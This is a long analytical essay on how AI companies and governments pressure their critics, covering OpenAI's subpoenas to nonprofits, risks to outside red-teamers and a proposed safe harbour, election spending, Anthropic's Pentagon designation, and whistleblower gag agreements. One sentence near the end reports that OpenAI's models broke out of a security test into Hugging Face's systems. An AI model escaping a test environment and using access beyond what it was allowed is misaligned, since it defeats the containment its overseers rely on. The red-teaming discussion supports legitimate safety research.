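In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit business, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients described the demands as intimidation, while OpenAI described them as a routine search for evidence in its legal fight with Elon Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted some of the exact wording to defend the company, so outsiders can compare those demands with its explanation, which is rarely possible in such disputes.

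### The lawsuit behind the subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the company. OpenAI filed counterclaims that April (OpenAI, 2025). On 12 August, a federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let OpenAI pursue its claim that Musk's lawsuits, posts and press statements amounted to a "years-long harassment campaign", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025).

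That claim gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics, because such payments would have been evidence of the campaign it alleged. OpenAI also suspected that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had been involved in the bid, and it subpoenaed Meta too. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta called the request "overly burdensome" and said OpenAI should seek the documents from those who had joined the bid. The nonprofits, which had far fewer lawyers, could object on much the same grounds, because Musk was already a party to the case and OpenAI could demand records of his donations from him.

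### What OpenAI demanded

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time staff. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served him with two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered them to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. He was travelling on 19 August when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston and his organisation each received a 15-page subpoena by email, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

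The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed the nine requests to Calvin that Kwon had published.

| What OpenAI requested from Calvin | Did the request depend on a link to Musk, his suspected allies or the bid? |
|---|---|
| Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| Documents on coordination with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI | Yes |
| Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
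| Documents on donations or loans from Musk | Yes |
| The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it | No |
| All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| Documents on any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Documents on the February 2025 bid or any other attempt to buy OpenAI | Yes |

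SB 53 is a California law that sets transparency rules for large AI companies and protects their whistleblowers. The legislature was still debating it when Calvin received the subpoena, and Encode was one of the bill's main supporters. The subpoena would have covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its documents on two other state bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring.

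OpenAI asked Johnston to name his funders and provide everything he had on its governance and investors, but didn't ask him about SB 53. He said that in practice the request meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner group, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had helped publish The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report based partly on confidential conversations with former employees. In a later interview, quoted by Landymore, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address.

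### Which groups had a link to the case

Encode had filed an amicus brief (advice to a court from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments against the restructuring. Kwon said this raised questions because Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, replied that the brief included funding information and that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief too. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, but anyone can check both points in the court file.

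According to Page, The Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the campaign group Ekō had not filed briefs. All three had campaigned against the restructuring and publicly criticised Musk.

OpenAI had more reason to question the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, because Musk had given it $10 million for research grants in 2015. The San Francisco Foundation, a charity concerned about what would happen to OpenAI's charitable assets, told Field that it had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and assured them it had no relationship with Musk.

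OpenAI also pursued the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). It was suspicious partly because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street had once been called Tesla Street, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported that OpenAI complained to California's political ethics regulator that CANI had broken lobbying laws and concealed ties to Musk. Such a complaint is a more proportionate way to investigate a suspected front group, because a regulator can examine the donors without giving their names to the company the group criticises.

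### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon gave OpenAI's reasons in two posts in October 2025, after Calvin had described the subpoenas on X. He said that OpenAI was defending itself against a competitor, that several organisations had sided with Musk after he sued, and that some of them, including The Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed". OpenAI wanted to know who was paying them. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was to learn whether the groups' backers held stakes in competing companies.

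Kwon denied that SB 53 was the target and said OpenAI had only proposed changes to the bill, not opposed it. Calvin disputed this, citing a letter from OpenAI to the governor whose proposals, he said, would have exempted any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon added that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, that the deputy was probably working part-time as a process server, and that the server had called Calvin to arrange the delivery.

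Some of this is persuasive. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, and sending a process server is an ordinary way to deliver a subpoena, even if the visit is alarming. Knowing who funds a critic also helps the public judge what the critic says.

But the habit of asking for too much doesn't explain why the request covered SB 53 at all. If OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind the bill, it could have asked only for documents about his role. The request mentions that role, but only as one example of what "all Documents and Communications concerning SB 53" would include. US federal rules also require lawyers who issue a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly, so they can't ask for everything and leave a three-person charity to negotiate a narrower request.

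Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for twenty years, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, considered Lee's phrase "scorched-earth" extremely exaggerated.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was the most prominent doubter inside the company. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He thought this danger came from many small, borderline decisions that nobody challenges, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. That fits Lee's explanation better than it fits a deliberate plan, though Achiam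 did not claim to know who had approved the wording. Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company had known.

### What the groups handed over

A person who receives a subpoena for documents in a US civil case can object in writing, and then doesn't have to hand over the disputed material unless a judge orders it. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over his private communications, and he said that OpenAI never replied. According to Kwon, the lawyers denied having some of the documents and refused to provide others, and the period for collecting evidence then closed. By the time Field interviewed him, Johnston had also avoided giving OpenAI everything it wanted. None of them described a court ruling on the demands.

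Calvin said that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI over its conduct in discovery more broadly. The judge had allowed some discovery about Musk's bid, but reconsidered in August 2025 after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that the judge blocked further discovery into the offer and Meta's part in it at the end of that month, finding that this discovery had to wait. This supports the complaint that OpenAI was asking for too much, but the order concerned Musk's offer and Meta, not the nonprofits.

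If OpenAI had asked a judge to enforce the SB 53 request, it would probably have struggled. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a dispute over California's ban on same-sex marriage, the Ninth Circuit protected a campaign's internal messages from the opposing side in a private lawsuit. It held that anyone seeking such messages must show that they are highly relevant and that the request is carefully tailored. That ruling bound the court hearing the Musk case. But if Calvin meant all nine requests when he said that OpenAI had no legal right to the information, he went too far, because the requests about Musk's money and the bid bore directly on OpenAI's counterclaims.

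### Costs to the groups

Encode found pro bono lawyers, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the previous year, so a $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of that. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought the requests would have a chilling effect and pointed out that fighting them in court would also be expensive. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal costs.

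Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. These refusals may be the most lasting harm anyone has described. Insurance replaces the small chance of a ruinous bill with a fixed yearly premium, which is what a group with few reserves most needs. An insurer that turns away one AI watchdog may turn away others, and criticizing AI companies would then be a greater financial risk for those groups, even if they had never received a subpoena.

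Calvin called the episode the most stressful of his professional life. He waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to give his full account because he did not want to distract from the bill, not because he was afraid. Johnston said a slightly less experienced or more easily frightened person might have been silenced. The subpoenaed groups kept campaigning, and Calvin's post brought them far more attention than they had before.

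Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought that the attention to the subpoenas distracted people from the question of who would control OpenAI's charitable assets. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury its critics in paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware ruled on the restructuring. They let it proceed that October, with conditions, and nothing suggests that the subpoenas changed their decision.

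The people most likely to have gone quiet are those named in the subpoenaed groups' files. A former OpenAI employee who had talked to Encode in confidence learned that OpenAI had asked for the messages, but wouldn't necessarily know that Encode had refused. A researcher could ask the groups how many former employees contacted them in the six months before August 2025 and in the six months after October, and compare the figures with those of a group that had received no subpoena.

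### After the jury's verdict

On 18 May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict therefore does not show whether the nonprofits' criticism was correct or whether any of them had worked with Musk.

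Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and getting ready for a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims. If that phase went ahead, OpenAI might ask again for the evidence about the bid that the magistrate judge had postponed, and could send new subpoenas for it.

OpenAI still says there is a campaign against it. A month before the verdict, Kwon urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). When a judge dismissed an xAI lawsuit over trade secrets in June, OpenAI called the suit another front in Musk's campaign of harassment, the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of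 stealing trade secrets* (2026) reported. OpenAI says on its website that there is evidence that Musk coordinated with Zuckerberg. Musk's hostility is well documented, but it doesn't mean the nonprofits act for him. In October 2025 Kwon was still asking who funded them and offered no evidence that Musk did.

### Were the subpoenas intimidation?

OpenAI's demands were out of proportion to its stated grievance. Six of the nine requests to Calvin fit the company's explanation, but the other three would have exposed the work of its political opponents whether or not Musk was involved with them. The requests also put other people at risk, because the files identified confidential sources and donors.

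It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant the subpoenas to intimidate. Its critics can point to the choice of targets, who all opposed the restructuring, and to the request about a pending bill. In OpenAI's favour, its counterclaims were genuine, it also subpoenaed Meta, and it did not pursue Calvin's documents after he objected, though a company that had already delivered its warning might also have stopped there. Nobody has published an internal message like those in the eBay case, where an executive wanted "to see ashes". On this evidence the subpoenas were excessive, and it is reasonable to suspect that somebody meant them to intimidate, but the public record doesn't prove it.

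### Testing AI models without permission

OpenAI's critics in this dispute mostly studied the company's structure and lobbying. People who study its products face a different risk because they usually have to use the company's own service. To learn whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a tester has to ask it to. Most AI companies' terms of service forbid such requests, and their automated filters can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who types the same words.

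In a hypothetical case, a company's filter flags one hostile prompt in fifty, and the company suspends any account with three flags. A researcher who needs to send 300 hostile prompts would expect six flags, and has about a 94 percent chance of losing the account before finishing. A company can therefore stop a study without anyone deciding to silence the researcher.

| Danger to the tester | Who controls it | Existing protection |
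|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the account | The company | An appeal, if the company offers one |
| Lawsuit for breach of the terms of service | The company | Any safe harbour the company has promised |
| Claim or prosecution under anti-hacking law | The company or a prosecutor | A 2021 Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the law, and a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security research |
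| Claim for bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted software | The company or a prosecutor | A temporary exemption for security research |

The last two protections were written for people who look for security flaws, and may not cover somebody who tests whether a model gives racist answers or dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from copyright law.

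Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products, referring to prompts that had led ChatGPT to reproduce the newspaper's articles. OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit and did not sue over the prompts, but a graduate student who read the argument could reasonably wonder how the company would describe her own tests.

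### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies make two commitments. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The legal commitment is not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting flaws, such as giving the company time to fix a problem and not invading users' privacy. A researcher who broke those rules would lose the protection, and a court could still decide whether the work was done in good faith. The technical commitment protects the researcher's account. Companies could let a university or another independent body vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers an explanation and a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter accompanying the proposal.

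Outside testers need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. With only one of these protections, a tester could still lose access halfway through a study or be sued over the published result. Involving an independent body in choosing testers also matters, because a company that decides alone can exclude people likely to embarrass it.

Companies have adopted parts of this proposal. After seeing a draft, OpenAI widened its existing promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a programme that gives outside researchers free access, and it has paid people to find ways around its safeguards. In October 2025 Google set up a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws in its AI products, but it excluded prompts that merely get a model to produce forbidden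 content. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting schemes for other businesses, published a standard AI safe harbour that its clients can adopt.

These measures help most with security flaws and with testing the company has invited, but do less for an uninvited critic who wants to publish evidence that a product harms its users. They are also voluntary, and a company can easily withdraw its promises, just as X rewrote its terms after losing to the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Companies do have reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a published method for defeating a safeguard can help people who want to do harm. Vetting by an independent body answers the first concern, and a period of private notice before publication reduces the second.

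A company that enforces its terms against everyone is not intimidating its critics, even if it blocks useful research. The tests for intimidation would suggest that it is if it suspended only people who published unflattering results, or tolerated a tester for months and then acted the day after an embarrassing article.

### Election spending against sponsors of AI laws

Legislators who want to regulate AI companies face pressure through elections. The best-known source is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates). It had raised more than $100 million by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it was opposing a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork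 of state rules.

Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Groups on the other side also raised money, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports candidates who favour regulation.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the news site Transformer, found that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and that groups favouring safety rules did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is some evidence that the industry's spending failed to frighten politicians away from the subject, but a national swing to the Democrats affected many of the same contests. Election results also don't show how many legislators quietly dropped a bill.

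Making a public example of one law's sponsor looks like intimidation under a literal reading of the definition. A super PAC that attacks Bores makes sponsoring such a bill riskier, and the attacks may be meant partly as a warning to other legislators. But Bores held public office and was asking voters for more power. Opponents are entitled to tell voters why they should refuse, and the voters decide. Bores could answer in the same campaign and raise money from people angered by the attacks. This is ordinary politics, and calling it intimidation would mean saying the same of groups that spend money against opponents of regulation.

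The exception would be advertising that incites threats or invents facts about a candidate. Unequal funding is also a fair complaint, but it concerns campaign finance and applies to other industries as much as to AI.

### Accusations from the White House

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape regulation for its own benefit. He argued that Anthropic was responsible for much of the push for state AI laws and that this push was damaging start-ups. Other opponents of regulation have made a related charge against nonprofits, pointing out that many of them depend on a few wealthy donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI.

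Both charges have some basis. Established companies in other industries have welcomed rules that small competitors could not afford to follow, and several AI safety groups do share funders. But the charges don't show that the warnings are false or insincere. SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest developers, so it is a poor example of a law designed to hurt start-ups.

Sacks publicly accused a company of bad motives, but the company could reply and he attached no penalty. Under *NRA v. Vullo*, that is ordinary political argument. If the government later took action against the same company, his post could become evidence of motive, as Andrew Ferguson's public statements did in the Media Matters case.

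### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government did act against Anthropic in 2026, over a different dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages the government and its contractors from buying a firm's products. Anthropic isn't a typical critic, since it is a technology company and competes with OpenAI, but it had publicly called certain military uses of AI unsafe, and it argued that the government was punishing it for saying so.

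In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

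The government's case starts from the fact that no agency has to buy a product on terms it dislikes. A military that depends on an AI model has a practical reason to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves or refuse to allow a use during an operation. On this view, the risk came from Anthropic's control over the software, not from its opinions.

On the other reading, the remedy went further than the Pentagon's grievance required. If the Pentagon objected to the contract's terms, it could have declined the contract and bought from another company, without a designation that warns other customers away. Other suppliers can also see from the designation what may happen if they insist on limits in public. Because both designations came from the same dispute, one court could focus mainly on the security rationale and another mainly on the speech, and they could reach opposite results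 while agreeing on most of the facts.

This case is closer to the legal idea of intimidation than the campaign spending or Sacks's post, because the government used official power against a company that had taken a public position, and one court found that it did so to punish speech. Because of the appeals ruling, that finding does not settle the matter. The effect on others would be easiest to see in what rival AI companies do next. If suppliers remove their published limits on military use soon after the designation, they may be acting out of fear, but they may also want to win the contracts Anthropic lost.

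## Current and former staff who speak out

Only staff know how long a company spent on safety tests before launching an AI model, or which results it left out of its published report. Their evidence could therefore settle questions that outsiders can't settle by testing the model or reading the company's filings. But a company has more power over its staff than over any outside critic. It pays their salaries, often decides when they can sell their shares, and can enforce the contracts they signed.

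### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, submitted a conference paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned that training these models uses a lot of energy, that the models absorb prejudices from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and that people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

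Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would discuss a date for leaving if Google did not meet her conditions. She also complained to colleagues on an internal mailing list that the company's diversity work achieved nothing. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper a day before the deadline instead of allowing two weeks for internal review, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice.

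A company may decline to put its name to a paper it considers weak. But a few more references could have answered Dean's scientific objection, and Google had a commercial interest in the technology the paper criticised. The public record doesn't show whether scientific or commercial concerns mattered more.

The paper appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, partly because of the dispute. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for its researchers' papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper. The company said she had moved confidential files out of its systems. She had been searching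 her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

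Companies commonly offer departing workers extra money in return for silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back part of its departing workers' past pay. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the workers had seven days to decide before the exit documents expired.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The blog post *OpenAI Exodus* reports that this was 85 percent of his family's net worth and that losing it would have left them with about $350,000.

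Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a clause in the company's exit agreements that threatened former employees' vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying that he had not known about the clause and that it should never have existed. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained similar clauses and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading every page. Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, as Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company rarely has to carry out a threat if nearly everyone complies.

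Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former staff from non-disparagement agreements unless the obligation was mutual. The follow-up post *OpenAI Fallout* raised doubts about whether the company had told everyone, and pointed out that anyone still bound could not say so.

William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future, more powerful systems, resigned in February 2024 and would not say why. In June, after OpenAI had released former staff from non-disparagement agreements, he publicly signed a letter criticising AI companies. His earlier silence had not meant he was content, which shows why silence is hard to interpret. One case proves little, though, particularly as Vox's reports had also made it more acceptable to speak.

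### The call for a right to warn

Saunders and Kokotajlo were among 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They argued that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

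Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how thin the specific charges were. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but after publication acknowledged that it had run a small trial without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The episode shows that insiders' evidence can be valuable but hard to assess, since the public could not have checked the claim if Microsoft had kept denying it.

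Platformer suggested that the signatories' contracts prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, because releasing people from a promise not to criticise does not release them from a promise to keep secrets. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but might still be barred from publishing test results to support the charge. Another possible explanation is that the signatories had few specific failures to report and were mainly worried about the future. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record.

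In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They said its staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC rewards for useful tips. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make them. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* confirms that OpenAI has dropped the rule on equity.

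### Meta and the author of *Careless People*

Facebook, now called Meta, fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, a public policy director, in 2017. In her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of cruelty and of courting the Chinese government. Meta began private arbitration over the non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator temporarily barred her from publicising the memoir and criticising the company, according to The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026).

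She did not take part in the hearing. PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit over $50,000-per-speech gag on its own whistleblower* reports her claim that Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years. The order applied whether or not she believed her statements were true. The arbitrator had no power over the publisher, Macmillan. It told Fortune (2025) that it was "appalled" by Meta's tactics and would keep promoting the book.

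Meta is seeking $50,000 from its former employee Sarah Wynn-Williams for each breach of their agreement. At a hearing in August 2026 it said she had accepted a $780,000 payout (Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*), so sixteen breaches would cost her more than the whole sum. It also wants her to surrender money connected with the alleged breaches, which may include what she earned from the attention that Meta's attempt to suppress her book attracted.

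In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued to have the order and the agreement set aside. In her complaint, *Sarah Wynn-Williams v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), she says she signed the agreement under duress. She says Meta made her signature a condition of health insurance for her and her two young children, and of her right to claim back more than $300,000 she had spent on company travel. She also says Meta fired her before she could submit all her evidence of sexual harassment by her manager. Meta has said that it dismissed her for poor performance and that an investigation found her allegations misleading.

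*‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta called the book "divorced from reality" and said an arbitrator had already ruled that it broke the agreement. That ruling was interim and made without hearing the author. Meta has a stronger point about the money, because a person who takes a large payment in return for a promise can't expect to keep the money and break the promise. But Meta has not sued her for defamation, which would require a court to decide whether the book was true.

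According to the complaint, Meta's representatives went to her public appearances and photographed her, but could document only that she said nothing about Meta or her book. Meta then asked for sanctions, arguing that she promotes the book whenever she draws attention to herself. Ortutay reports that Meta also objected when she sat silently on a literary festival panel, because the other panellists were critics of the company. These are her lawyers' allegations, and no court has ruled on them. If they are accurate, Meta was treating simply appearing beside its critics as a possible breach.

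*Careless People* sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States and reached the top of the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The order may have increased sales through the Streisand effect, but it came the day after publication, so there were no normal sales for comparison, and a memoir about Zuckerberg might have sold well anyway.

The book's author testified to Congress in April 2025 and gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, but Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* reports that the order still prevented her from discussing her time at Facebook. In a *Guardian* essay quoted in Wilkins's *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (2026), she wrote, "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself."

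Political Quarterly adds that such threats create fear well beyond the people they target. That is likely, but some former Meta staff still spoke out. In September 2025 two former researchers told the Senate that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, and a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued it over his dismissal. The law protects statements made to Congress or in court more than it protects those in a memoir. These critics may have chosen those routes because of what happened to Wynn-Williams, though whistleblowers had used them long before.

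### How a contract can silence without a threat

A contract can keep a person quiet for years without any letter from a lawyer. Wynn-Williams signed her agreement in 2017, more than seven years before she published the book that Meta used it against.

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI company with $1 million in vested equity and no particular complaints. She would lose the equity if she refused to sign the exit agreement, and signing seems to cost her nothing, so she signs. Two years later she learns that a danger she once raised was never fixed, and a journalist calls. If she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the company would cancel her equity for talking, returning the call has an expected cost of $20,000 and no benefit to her. She doesn't call back. Nobody has threatened her, and the company may not know that she had anything to say.

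If the agreement itself is secret, the journalist will not learn why she stayed silent. Her former colleagues can't warn new recruits about the terms either, so people join without knowing what the company will ask of them when they leave.

A company can use equity as pressure without cancelling it. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without the company's cooperation, and a former employee may fear exclusion from the next sale. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, and OpenAI is preparing one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Once anyone can trade the shares, former staff should depend less on the company's goodwill, but current staff will still lose the shares they have not yet earned if the company dismisses them.

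Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A rival could copy an unpublished training method, and a hostile government could use details of a laboratory's security to steal a model. Criminals may exploit a published weakness in a safeguard before the company has repaired it. Staff may also be less willing to admit mistakes if they expect colleagues to publish their messages. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed.

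These reasons justify confidentiality agreements, which protect particular information, but they do much less to justify non-disparagement agreements, which cover opinions and facts that are already public. They also don't explain why a company would hide its rules for reporting concerns. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, asked AI companies to publish these rules in 2025, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted or updated such rules.

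Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that reports under OpenAI's policy went to its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The article added that OpenAI could dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed staff might lose large future payouts. Even if a policy promises not to punish people who report concerns, an employee still has to judge whether managers would find another reason to dismiss her.

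### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, or to adopt or enforce contracts that prevent such reports. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits it with requiring a secure channel for concerns and notices of employees' rights. Lawfare called the protections robust. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Both judgements are defensible, because the protections are strong but cover few people.

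| Law | Status | Who is protected | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose work includes assessing or managing the gravest risks | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself, to officials or inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in the US Congress | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | A "substantial and specific" danger to health, safety or national security, or a breach of the law, to officials or inside the company |
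| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, to the company or officials, and in some cases to the public |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in.

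Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected her from retaliation. SB 53 would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the break-in threatened dozens of lives or a billion dollars. The proposed federal standard is easier to meet, and judges have long experience with it because it already applies to federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues are not neutral, since one of them, Koch, founded AIWI, but their comparison of the two standards is sound.

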